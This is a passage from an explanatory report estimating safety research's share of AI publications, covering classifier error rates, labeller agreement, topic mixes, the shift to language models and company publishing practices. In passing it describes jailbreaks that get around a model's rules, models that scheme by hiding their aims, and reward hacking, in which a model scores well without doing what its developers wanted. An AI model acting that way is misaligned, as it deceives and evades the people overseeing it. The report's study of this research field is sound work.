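False positives could explain the whole rise only if their rate had grown about thirteenfold between 2020 and 2025. Silva and Oduro confirmed 34 safety papers out of 6,946 in 2020, so even if all 34 were mistakes, the false-positive rate was about 0.5 percent. At that rate, false positives would account for no more than 0.5 points of the 6.4 percent share in 2025. The rate may have grown somewhat, because a classifier makes more mistakes when more papers come close to meeting the definition.

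### How errors could affect ETO's figures

ETO published recall and precision for its classifier but not a false-positive rate, which we can calculate for the validation articles. For every 100 safety articles, the classifier found 79.8 and missed 20.2. Its precision was 73.1 percent, so it also wrongly marked 29.4 other articles as safety (derived: 79.8 ÷ 0.731 − 79.8). Its F1 score for non-safety articles was 88.7 percent, which means it correctly rejected about 195 of them. Its false-positive rate was therefore about 13 percent (derived: 29.4 ÷ 224).

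The rate across all AI articles must be much lower, because at 13 percent the classifier would have labelled at least 13 percent of AI research as safety, and ETO's figure is 2 to 3 percent. The validation articles were unusually hard to classify because ETO had chosen articles for hand-labelling that might be related to safety. By the same arithmetic, about 31 percent of them were related to safety (derived: 100 ÷ 324). The published precision therefore doesn't show what fraction of the articles on the Almanac's safety page are really about safety.

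The smooth-growth estimates for ETO's first window put the measured share at 1.7 percent in 2017 and 3.2 percent in 2022. The table below shows what the true shares would be with a recall of 79.8 percent and three possible false-positive rates. All the figures are derived by solving the formula for the true share:

| False-positive rate | True share, 2017 | True share, 2022 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
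| 0% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 1.9 |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 2.8% | 3.2 |

ETO acknowledges that the classifier sometimes produces false positives, so the first row is probably too optimistic. If even a modest number of papers were false positives, the share ETO was trying to measure could have tripled in five years instead of nearly doubling.

### How well the labels agree

Researchers often check labels by having a second person or model label some of the same papers. Cohen's kappa measures how much more often the two agree than they would by chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning complete agreement.

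Silva and Oduro checked their first pass with a second model, Gemma 4, and the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in 98 percent of cases (kappa 0.89). Both ethics and safety papers count as "keep", so this figure doesn't measure how well the models agree on which papers are ethics and which are safety. Across all four classes, the models agreed in 95 percent of cases (kappa 0.85).

Even 98 percent agreement leaves about 1,400 of the collection's 69,290 papers in dispute (derived: 0.02 × 69,290), compared with 8,374 that the first pass kept. The disagreements largely cancel out in the total. The second model would have kept 12.5 percent of papers, compared with 12.1 percent in the first pass.

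The models agreed less on how central safety or ethics is to a paper. They gave the same answer in 85 percent of cases, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. About 77 percent of papers passed this test, so two models would often agree by chance. Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that is less affected when one answer is very common, was 0.79.

The second model also seems to have passed more papers than the original. A kappa of 0.46 with 85 percent agreement implies that the two models would agree on 72 percent of papers by chance (derived: (0.85 − 0.46) ÷ (1 − 0.46)). If the original model passed 77 percent of papers, the second must have passed about 91 percent (derived from 0.77x + 0.23(1 − x) = 0.72). Using the second model's labels would raise the combined number of safety and ethics papers by nearly a fifth.

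The researcher who judged the disputed cases agreed with the original label in 29 of the 34 disagreements about centrality, but in only 12 of the 30 about the first pass. In the other 18, the model had kept a paper it should have dropped, such as one on bias in the statistical sense. This suggests that the first pass seldom missed a relevant paper, at least among those on which the models disagreed.

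The weak agreement on centrality matters most for the growth factor. If the first pass kept 1.4 points more than the second in every year, 34 of about 133 safety papers from 2020 passed the centrality test (26 percent), compared with 1,282 of about 1,570 from 2025 (82 percent). A more lenient test would therefore add proportionally far more papers to 2020 than to 2025, and the thirteenfold growth would shrink.

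Roytburg and Miller report higher agreement. Two people checked 120 of their language model's decisions about whether papers belonged to ethics or safety at all. Using a shared definition, the two had a kappa of 0.925 with each other, and their agreement with the model was 0.91 and 0.94. But people who apply one definition consistently can still disagree with another team about most of the safety papers.

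ETO reports that its labellers agreed on 75 percent of the articles, but it doesn't give a kappa. If both groups of labellers marked 31 percent of the articles as safety, they would have agreed on 57 percent by chance, and kappa would be about 0.41 (derived: (0.75 − 0.573) ÷ (1 − 0.573)). This is much lower than the kappas for the other two studies' decisions about which papers to keep, but ETO's articles were chosen to include many borderline cases.

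### The main estimates compared

The table below covers the main estimates. The growth factors are derived and apply to the annual share. Where the share column gives a single figure or a range, it is a window share:

| Source | Definition | Collection | Period | Share | Growth factor of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Broad | English-language AI articles | 2017–2022 | 2–2.5% | 1.9 |
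| ETO | Broad | English-language AI articles | 2018–2023 | About 2% | 1.9 if AI articles grew as in 2017–2022 |
| ETO | Broad | English-language AI articles | 2019–2024 | 2.9–3.2% | 1.2 for the United States, 2.1 for China |
| Roytburg and Miller | Broad | Twelve conferences | 2020–2025 | 2.8–3.4% | No annual shares |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Broad, by keyword | Machine learning and language-processing conferences | 2022–2025 | 9% to 12% | 1.3 |
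| Stanford HAI | Security and safety, by keyword | Six conferences | 2020–2025 | 3.1% to 4.0% | 1.3 |
| *A genealogy of AI safety* | Safety phrases, by keyword | arXiv computer science papers | 2022–2025 | 0.5% to 2.5% | 4.8 |
| Silva and Oduro | Narrow | Ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 0.5% to 6.4% | 13 |
| Language-model count of three conferences | Narrow | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (2026 without NeurIPS) | 2019–2026 | 0.3% to 8.3% | 25 |

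## Is the rise since 2023 new safety work or the field's move to language models?

Both contributed to the rise, but the move to language models probably accounts for more of it. From 2022 to early 2025, language-model papers grew from a small minority of AI papers on arXiv to about 30 percent. That growth would have produced many more papers that now count as safety even if researchers had been no more interested in safety than before. Their interest also grew, as papers on the difficulties of alignment rose from 1.9 to 5.2 percent of language-model papers over the same period.

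The rise has three possible explanations. More researchers may have chosen to work on safety problems. Language models may have made old safety questions testable, since anyone can now ask a chatbot for help with a crime and count how often it refuses. Or researchers may have moved much the same work to language models, where it is more likely to be classified as safety research.

### What the new papers are about

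Silva and Oduro gave each of their 2,182 safety papers one main topic. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72 percent. The yearly count of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers used nearly the same topics. The percentages in this table are derived where the studies give only counts:

| Main topic | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Three conferences, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (34.9%) | 657 (28.2%) |
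| Red-teaming | 422 (19.3%) | 286 (12.3%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 (5.8%) | 298 (12.8%) |
| Alignment training | 398 (18.2%) | 457 (19.6%) |
| Safeguards, such as filters around a model | 124 (5.7%) | 199 (8.5%) |
| Scalable oversight, or supervising work that people can't easily check | 113 (5.2%) | 164 (7.0%) |
| Scheming, control, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk | 28 (1.3%) | 101 (4.3%) |
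| Everything else | 209 (9.6%) | 166 (7.1%) |

Red-teaming and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberately misleading inputs) overlap, and the two studies divide papers between them differently. Together, the two topics make up 25 percent of the safety papers in each study.

Of the 28 papers in the second-to-last row, 14 are on scheming (in which a model hides its aims), 11 on dangerous capabilities, 2 on control and 1 on biological risks. Silva and Oduro point out that these are the catastrophic risks the field bases its public case on. The three-conference count has more such papers, partly because it includes 2026, but they are still a small minority. A red-teaming paper can also deal with a dangerous capability that isn't its main topic.

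The mix of topics changed a great deal between 2020 and 2025. Silva and Oduro give each group's share of safety papers, from which we can estimate the number of papers and their share of all accepted papers:

| Group | Share of safety papers, 2020 and 2025 | Papers, 2020 and 2025 (derived) | Share of all papers, 2020 and 2025 (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and monitoring | 55.9% and 32.5% | 19 and 417 | 0.27% and 2.1% |
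| Attacks, alignment training, safeguards and evaluations | 18% and 60% | 6 and 769 | 0.09% and 3.8% |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% and 0.6% | 6 and 8 | 0.09% and 0.04% |

Attacks, alignment training, safeguards and evaluations account for 61 percent of the added papers (derived: (769 − 6) ÷ (1,282 − 34)). Silva and Oduro link the growth in these topics to the release of chat models. Agent foundations is mathematical work that needs no language model. The number of papers on it hardly changed while the other topics grew, although Silva and Oduro write that it almost disappeared.

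The mix of topics in 2020 is uncertain because there were so few safety papers that year. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In both counts, interpretability and work on chat models make up most of the later growth.

### How a change of model changes the label

Under one of Silva and Oduro's rules, adversarial robustness counts as reliability for narrow vision models but as safety for language models and agents. A researcher might have studied in 2020 how small changes to a photograph make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, and in 2024 how a string of odd characters makes a chatbot give instructions it would normally refuse. Only the 2024 paper would count as safety work, even though the methods are similar.

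Under the rule, the safety share can rise without anyone deciding to work on safety. There is still a reasonable case for the rule, because a chatbot that gives out dangerous instructions might cause harm, while a misread photograph of a panda harms nobody.

This rule can explain only part of the rise. Even if all 549 papers on red-teaming and adversarial robustness were old robustness work under a new label, and all of them appeared in 2025, removing them would leave 733 safety papers that year, or 3.6 percent of the total (derived: (1,282 − 549) ÷ 20,160). That is more than seven times the share in 2020.

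Relabelling is less of a concern for interpretability, because interpretability work can count as safety even on toy models. Interpretability and monitoring together grew by a factor of 7.6 as a share of all papers (derived: (417 ÷ 20,160) ÷ (19 ÷ 6,946)). Some relabelling is still possible, because a researcher may have moved from highlighting the pixels behind a classifier's answer, which counts as reliability, to tracing how a language model stores facts, which counts as safety.

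Counting reliability papers by year under the same rules would be a better test. If relabelling were the main cause, the share of reliability papers should have fallen as the share of safety papers rose.

### Safety's share of language-model papers

Measuring safety's share of only the papers about language models removes most of the effect of the field's move to language models. If that share stayed flat, the move alone could explain the rise.

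Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, came close to measuring this. They collected nearly 250,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025 from arXiv, leading language-processing conferences and ICLR. They kept those with language-model keywords and used a model to rate, from 0 to 5, how much each abstract discussed the limitations of language models. The model's ratings agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with each other (weighted kappa of 0.74 and 0.75, respectively). They then sorted papers rated 3 or higher by topic, allowing more than one topic per paper.

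The figures below are percentages of all language-model papers on arXiv, not just of those about limitations. The last column is derived:

| Limitation discussed | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Early 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human values or safety rules | 1.87% | 3.78% | 4.51% | 5.23% | 2.8 |
| Security, such as attacks on a model | 1.04% | 2.74% | 3.78% | 3.68% | 3.5 |
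| Bias and fairness | 3.73% | 4.14% | 4.25% | 4.12% | 1.1 |
| Generalisation to new tasks or inputs | 5.88% | 5.99% | 5.83% | 5.95% | 1.0 |

Safety topics grew as a share of language-model papers. At the conferences, security rose from 1.2 percent of these papers in 2022 to 3.5 percent in 2024. The field's move to language models can't explain these gains, because every paper in the comparison is about language models.

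Papers on limitations of any kind also grew from about a tenth of language-model papers to about a third. Kostikova and colleagues warn that a topic's growing share may simply reflect this. But if researchers had only become more willing to discuss weaknesses of every kind, the shares for bias and generalisation should also have risen, and they barely did. Alignment and security also made up a growing share of the limitations papers themselves.

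The growth in security is better established than the growth in alignment. Kostikova and colleagues sorted the arXiv papers with two different methods, and both found security rising, but only one produced a separate alignment topic. The study leaves out safety papers that say little about limitations, as some interpretability papers do, so these percentages are not safety's full share of language-model papers.

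We can now compare the two causes. For safety papers about language models,

share of AI papers = (language-model papers ÷ AI papers) × (safety papers on language models ÷ language-model papers)

Kostikova and colleagues report that language-model papers grew nearly eightfold as a share of the arXiv collection between 2022 and 2025. That figure seems to compare the beginning and end of the period, while the topic percentages are yearly averages. In their yearly counts, the share of papers with a language-model keyword rose by a factor of only 3.5, from 10.9 to 38.1 percent (derived: 5,726 ÷ 52,642 and 8,688 ÷ 22,791). The keywords also matched some papers on other subjects, so the true factor for yearly averages is probably between 3.5 and 8.

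Alignment's share of language-model papers grew by a factor of 2.8, while language models' share of all AI papers grew by a factor of between 3.5 and 8. Multiplying the two shows that alignment's share of all AI papers grew by a factor of between about 10 and 22. The move to language models contributed the larger factor at both ends of that range.

Alignment's share of language-model papers doubled in 2023 and then grew by less than 20 percent a year. That fits the jump in safety's share at the 2024 conferences, because many of the papers presented there date from 2023.

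ETO's figures for large language models give a different result. ETO counted more than 130,000 English-language articles on them from 2019 to 2024, with growth of 886 percent, a factor of 9.86. For the two largest producers, we can set these beside the safety figures:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model articles, 2019–2024 | 19,925 | 37,377 |
| Growth in language-model articles | 288% | 691% |
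| Growth in safety articles | 66% | 365% |
| Safety growth factor relative to language models (derived) | 1.66 ÷ 3.88 = 0.43 | 4.65 ÷ 7.91 = 0.59 |

If growth was smooth, American researchers published about 1,500 articles each on safety and language models in 2019. In 2024 they published about 2,500 on safety and 5,900 on language models (all figures derived). Of the eight countries on both of ETO's lists, all except India had slower growth in safety articles than in language-model articles.

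This does not contradict Kostikova and colleagues. ETO's safety articles cover all kinds of AI, including older work on robustness and explainability that did not grow nearly as fast as language-model research. Safety's share of language-model articles could have risen even though safety articles overall grew more slowly than language-model articles. To calculate that share from ETO's data, we would need the number of articles labeled as both safety and language-model research, which the country tables do not include.

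### Old questions on new models

Papers from one workshop show in more detail how research questions changed once chat models appeared. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sorted all 144 papers in the proceedings of TrustNLP, a yearly workshop on trustworthy language processing. The workshop kept the same broad subject, so a change in its papers is less likely to be just a new label for the same work.

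The number of papers rose from 8 in 2022 to 28 in 2023, the first edition after ChatGPT. The number on robustness went from zero in the first two editions to between 5 and 8 a year. Before chat models, robustness researchers mostly altered a model's inputs to make it fail. Now they also try to persuade a model to break its rules, sometimes using the model itself to write the attack.

Explainability had 9 papers in the first two years, fell to 2 in 2025 and rose to 13 in 2026. The early papers mostly explained individual decisions after the fact. In the recent ones, researchers look for the internal features that produce a model's behaviour and change them to see what happens. Researchers have long asked why a model gives a particular answer, but they now have new tools and more interesting models to study.

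The numbers are small, and Gupta and colleagues had the most trouble labelling safety. Before they settled disagreements, agreement between the human labels for ethics and safety and those of two language models was only 0.51 to 0.53 (kappa). Still, the workshop's history supports the idea that chat models made some old questions easier to study, and it also shows why new work is hard to tell apart from relabelled work. A paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's rules) continues the study of adversarial inputs but also deals with a danger that earlier image classifiers did not pose.

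### Who writes the papers

If the rise came mostly from people who set out to work on safety, we might expect many of the additional papers to have connections to safety organisations or their funders. For the three-conference count, each safety paper's first page and acknowledgments were searched for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was a real connection or just a mention.

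The developers found a tie to an organisation on the list for 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 (56 percent), but for only 150 of 954 in 2026 (16 percent). Another 45 had no retrievable full text. Most of the growth therefore came from researchers with no visible tie to those organisations. The developers estimate that they missed about 10 percent of affiliations. Correcting for this would raise the 2026 figure to about 17 percent (derived: 150 ÷ 0.9 ÷ 954).

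The share of all accepted papers connected to the safety organisations also rose, from 0.19 to 1.25 percent, a factor of 6.8 (derived: 5 ÷ 2,701 and 150 ÷ 11,979). This is some of the best evidence that more people chose to work on safety, since many of these authors had joined a safety programme or received money for safety work. But the starting figure is based on only five papers, and the list of organisations includes large AI companies that also do many other kinds of research.

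Across all years, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a connection. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, led 48 papers, slightly more than the Canadian institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). The developers warn that their method credited Mila with too many papers. If any author's affiliation counts, the companies lead, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Open Philanthropy is listed as a funder on 120 papers, and the next largest charitable funder on 10.

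Under the broad definition, safety authors seem to resemble other AI researchers even more closely. Carnegie Mellon University (646 articles) and Tsinghua University (588) top ETO's list of organisations publishing on safety, and both are among the ten largest producers of language-model articles. The car-parts maker Robert Bosch published 93 safety articles, more than Nvidia.

The 804 safety papers from 2026 without a connection could come from two groups of researchers. Some may have left other subjects because they were worried about AI. Others may have worked on robustness or language processing for years and moved to language models when the rest of their field did. Comparing these researchers' recent papers with those they published before 2023 would help separate the groups.

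### When preference training stopped being called safety

Work can also drop out of the safety count when its label changes, as happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To teach systems goals that are hard to write down, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained them in 2017 on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. The same approach later made language models much more useful, and Kostikova and colleagues now describe it as foundational to training major models.

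A keyword search of arXiv found 43 RLHF papers from 2022 and 1,777 from 2025. Someone using the labels of 2017 might have counted them all as safety papers, although some use RLHF only to improve code or make conversation more pleasant.

Counting all of these papers would raise the growth in safety's share of computer science papers from a factor of 4.8 to 6.4, if none were already among the safety papers on arXiv. The share would rise from 0.57 percent in 2022 to 3.7 percent in 2025 (derived: (427 + 43) ÷ 81,991 and (3,813 + 1,777) ÷ 152,218). Some papers surely appear in both counts, so the real effect is smaller.

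The conference counts include part of this work under alignment training, which makes up almost a fifth of their safety papers. A paper belongs there if its authors want a model to behave as people intend, rather than just to perform better, but the abstract may not make that clear.

### The charge of safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a group led by the Center for AI Safety, argued that a good deal of research presented as safety was measuring general ability. It defined safetywashing as presenting a technique as safety research when the technique improves safety no more than it improves a model's other properties. For example, a company could train a larger model, see its score on a "safety" benchmark rise, and advertise this as progress on safety.

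They tested whether safety benchmarks (standard tests of safety) simply rank models by ability:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and put each test on the same scale.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. A model's value on this combination is its capabilities score. It captured about 71 percent of the variation between the chat models.
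3. For each safety benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' safety scores and capabilities scores. This compares rankings, so 100 percent means that the two scores put the models in exactly the same order.

Two common tests of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of 78.7 and 62.1 percent with a combined score for general ability. Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that preference tests are very similar to other tests of ability, partly because people prefer answers from smarter models. The comparison slightly overstates the similarity, because a combined score contains less noise than a single test and so tends to correlate more strongly with anything related to it.

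Defenders of alignment research argue that a model's abilities may carry over to new situations while its good behaviour does not, so alignment needs separate work even if abilities and behaviour usually improve together. Ren and colleagues replied that if such failures persist in more capable models, the existing alignment tests do not capture them, which is a criticism of the tests more than of the research goal. They also acknowledged that a safety test is not good just because its scores have a low correlation with ability.

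Silva and Oduro cite this work as a reason for keeping reliability separate from safety. The criticism could still apply to some of their alignment-training papers, but it applies less to interpretability papers, whose value seldom depends on a model's score on a preference test.

Later work suggests that safety and capability have become less correlated on some measures. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation between capability and misalignment of −0.45 for an original group of 21 models, but only −0.16 for an enlarged group of 40. Among models from the same organisation, the correlations varied in sign and averaged near zero. Models of similar capability differed in safety by developer, which suggests that developers' choices matter. The 2024 study used different tests, so these findings do not overturn its result for preference benchmarks.

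*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, also describes ability and safety as only partly correlated. Training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general improvement would predict, which is close to what Ren and colleagues asked of safety research.

Greater ability may also make a model less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which might be considered less safe than the much weaker GPT-2 because it is capable enough to help design a weapon. On this view, a model's safety depends partly on who uses it and for what, which a correlation between two sets of test scores can't measure.

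## What share of the leading AI companies' publications is about safety?

Between 2020 and early 2025, about one in six generative AI papers from five leading companies was about safety or reliability, compared with one in eight from six American universities. But companies don't publish all their research. If they publish a larger share of their safety work than of their work on making models more capable, safety's share of all their research is lower than one in six.

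### Companies compared with universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. They searched OpenAlex for papers from these institutions whose title or abstract included a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic, so they added research papers and posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. This gave them 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025.

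To find the safety papers, they first searched for keywords such as "evaluation", "bias" and "security", and about half of the papers contained at least one. They then used one of OpenAI's models to check the titles and abstracts of these papers. This ruled out roughly two-thirds of them and left 1,178, or 12.5 percent of the total (derived: 1,178 ÷ 9,439). The definition of safety is broad and includes privacy, bias, governance and tests of what a model can do, so some of these papers may be ordinary benchmarks of ability.

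The row labelled "all generative AI" in the published counts leaves out the safety papers, since the two rows must be added together to reach the total of 9,439. The companies' safety share is therefore 15 percent. Dividing the safety count by the "all generative AI" count would wrongly give 18 percent.

| | Safety and reliability papers | Other generative AI papers | Safety share (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
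| Companies, each paper counted in full | 383 | 2,157 | 15.1% |
| Universities, each paper counted in full | 795 | 6,104 | 11.5% |
| Companies, adjusted for authorship | 255 | 1,272 | 16.7% |
| Universities, adjusted for authorship | 438 | 3,140 | 12.2% |

The adjusted counts divide each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper.

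The search terms could explain part of the gap between companies and universities. "Transformer" is the name of the design behind most language models, but also of a piece of electrical equipment. Universities have electrical engineering departments, so the search may have added more irrelevant papers to their denominator than to the companies'.

The companies differ from one another much more than companies differ from universities. Strauss and colleagues don't give a share for each company, but we can work out rough limits from their chart, which appears to rank the companies by number of safety papers. Google DeepMind comes first and Anthropic second. Judging by the chart's scale, Google DeepMind had fewer than 150 of the 255 safety papers, so the other four companies had at least 105. Anthropic had the most of those four, so at least 26 of its 62 papers were about safety, or 42 percent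 (derived: 105 ÷ 4 = 26). Google DeepMind's share was at most about 15 percent (derived: 150 ÷ 969).

Microsoft published 369 papers, six times as many as Anthropic, but ranks below it in number of safety papers, so Anthropic's safety share was at least six times Microsoft's. But Anthropic published too few papers to explain the companies' lead over the universities. The other four companies together had a safety share of between 13 and 16 percent (derived: (255 − 62) ÷ 1,465 and (255 − 26) ÷ 1,465).

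### Work on systems already in use

Strauss and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether researchers study AI systems after companies release them. They argue that companies concentrate on alignment and testing before release, and neglect harms that appear once people use a product. To measure this, they searched for words related to eight high-risk areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The search matched 67 company papers (4 percent) and 217 university papers (6 percent), adjusted for authorship.

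These are percentages of all generative AI papers, not just safety papers. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary of the study, describes the 4 percent as a share of the companies' safety research and the other 96 percent as research on concerns before release. That can't be right, because many of the matching papers are not safety papers. For example, only 18 percent of the finance papers and 26 percent of the medical papers were about safety.

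If these percentages apply equally to companies and universities, about 32 of the companies' 255 safety papers, or 12 percent, were on the eight areas (derived by multiplying each area's company papers by its safety percentage). That is three times the figure in the summary.

The keywords are also a loose test of whether a paper is about systems in use. They include "hallucinations", which researchers often study in the laboratory, and "reward-hacking", in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted. They would miss a study of a released chatbot that used none of the listed words. Strauss and colleagues had two language models review the testing and evaluation papers, and the models classified 15 to 35 percent as dealing substantively with systems after release, with little difference between companies and universities.

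A newer count would be useful because the companies have released many more products since March 2025. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) published a peer-reviewed version of the study in *IEEE Access*, but it uses the same 9,439 papers.

### Company blogs and a publications index

A more recent analysis, Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), goes up to the end of 2025. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, estimated from each item's title alone the probability that it was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the share changed over time.

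Finke found that safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. The post shows the shares as curves and gives no percentages in its text. The 90 percent confidence intervals for the three companies overlap or nearly do, so the ranking of the companies is uncertain.

The small number of posts explains why. OpenAI published 59 over ten years, or about six a year. If half of a company's posts are typically about safety, the share in any six posts has a 90 percent margin of error of about 34 percentage points (derived: 1.645 × √(0.25 ÷ 6)). The margin is 20 points for Anthropic, with about 17 posts a year, and 9 points for Google DeepMind, with about 78 papers a year. A fitted curve has a somewhat smaller margin of error because it also uses data from neighbouring years.

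Rounding the probabilities adds another source of error. Ten papers that each have a 40 percent probability of being about safety would count as zero safety papers, although about four of them should be about safety if the probabilities are accurate. There could be many such cases, because it's often unclear from the title alone whether a paper is about safety.

Even a much larger sample would not make the companies comparable. A company chooses what to put on its blog partly for publicity, while a publications index lists papers regardless of public interest. Google DeepMind's index includes a lot of scientific and applied work, which lowers its safety share. OpenAI seems to be more selective than Anthropic about what it posts. Finke thinks Google DeepMind's figure is probably the closest of the three to the share of researchers' time spent on safety.

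Anthropic's decline may also come from where the company publishes. It has a separate website for alignment research, where a reader of the analysis found at least 15 posts that Finke's count had missed. If 8 of 20 posts on the main blog in a given year were about safety, adding 15 alignment posts would raise the share from 40 to 66 percent (derived: 23 ÷ 35). Finke suggests another explanation, that the people at Anthropic who work on capabilities and products such as Claude Code have begun to post more, which could lower the share without any cut in safety research.

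Papers at major conferences would be a more uniform basis for comparison. But the three-conference count described earlier gives only the number of safety papers from each of these companies, not their total number of papers, so it can't be used to calculate a share.

### An earlier count of company safety papers

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They did not count the companies' other papers, so this is a numerator without a denominator. Their definition covers technical work on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, and they assigned each paper to one topic:

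| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving how models learn from human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability of a model's internal workings | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous skills | 2 |
| Deliberately built examples of misaligned models | 1 |
| Safety among several interacting AI systems | 0 |
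| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

The total depends heavily on the search method. The first version of the report included only 61 papers, according to a summary by IAPS, the think tank that published it. A programming error had excluded some relevant papers, and correcting it raised the count to 80, an increase of 31 percent.

In the comments on Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024), the researcher Arthur Conmy estimated that the data still missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work. One of the report's authors replied that those papers had none of the listed keywords in their titles and weren't linked on the company's website. By contrast, the report counted Anthropic's informal "Circuit Updates" because the company's site called them papers. As in Finke's analysis, how much safety research a company appeared to do depended partly on its own website.

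### How unpublished research changes the share

All three studies count only what the companies made public. A company's published share equals safety's share of its research only if the company is equally likely to publish safety results and other results. More exactly, the ratio of safety papers to other papers depends on two things:

published safety ÷ published other = (all safety ÷ all other) × (fraction of safety published ÷ fraction of other published)

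Suppose a company produces 100 safety results and 900 other results, so that safety is always 10 percent of its research. Its published share could still be almost anything:

| Safety results published | Other results published | Safety's share of publications |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% |
| 80% | 40% | 80 ÷ 440 = 18% |
| 80% | 20% | 80 ÷ 260 = 31% |
| 40% | 20% | 40 ÷ 220 = 18% |
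| 20% | 40% | 20 ÷ 380 = 5% |

A company can therefore raise its safety share just by publishing less of its capabilities research. Between the first row and the third, it still publishes 80 safety papers, but their share triples because it publishes fewer other papers.

A modest difference in how readily companies publish safety results and other results would explain their lead over the universities. If universities publish both equally readily, the underlying shares would be the same if companies published safety results only 1.4 times as readily as other results (derived: (255 ÷ 1,272) ÷ (438 ÷ 3,140)). If companies publish safety results twice as readily, safety makes up about 9 percent of their generative AI research, less than at the universities.

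Companies probably publish safety work more readily than research on making models more capable. Publishing a new training method helps competitors, while a paper on the risks of AI can improve a company's reputation. Researchers familiar with the companies commonly assume that most of the companies' work on improving leading language models stays private, though nobody outside the companies has the figures to prove it.

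Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why safety research might stay private too. Some safety methods also make a model more useful, so publishing them would help competitors. Details of a safeguard could help people get around it. Companies may also not want to spend the time to write a paper. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research fairly harmless to publish and some work on resisting attacks less so, so published papers may also give a misleading picture of which safety topics a company works on.

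### Publishing rules in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence of a change in policy concerns Google DeepMind. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers it considered strategically sensitive. One of its researchers could no longer imagine the company releasing something like its 2017 transformer paper, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

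The restrictions affected more than capability research. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also told the Financial Times that the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Some of that work could well count as safety research. Finke also mentions safety researchers at Google DeepMind who report more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. This is second-hand evidence from a few people, but it suggests that the new rules reduced both the number of safety papers and the total number of papers.

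An embargo can distort the most recent figures even if every paper eventually appears. Finke's count ends in December 2025, so it would miss any paper that was ready in the second half of the year but had to wait six months. If most of those papers were about capabilities, the slight rise in Google DeepMind's safety share could be partly due to the delay.

Publication counts had begun to fall before the reports of the new rules. Strauss and colleagues found fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind. They suggest the company was deliberately publishing less and moving from research towards products. However, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no such products to protect, also published notably fewer. Incomplete records for 2024 may explain part of the drop everywhere.

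Other companies publish few formal papers. A 2026 preprint by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues covers 317 private AI companies valued at over $1 billion. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint, and together the companies led only about 0.1 percent of AI papers in 2025, as Xu Yue (许悦, 2026) reported in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"). Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria. The study did not count blog posts or technical reports, where many AI companies now describe their work.

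Disputes over publication now extend to outside safety tests. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon agreed that they should have editorial independence. But Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies were worried about trade secrets. Another person familiar with past dealings said that the information companies want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

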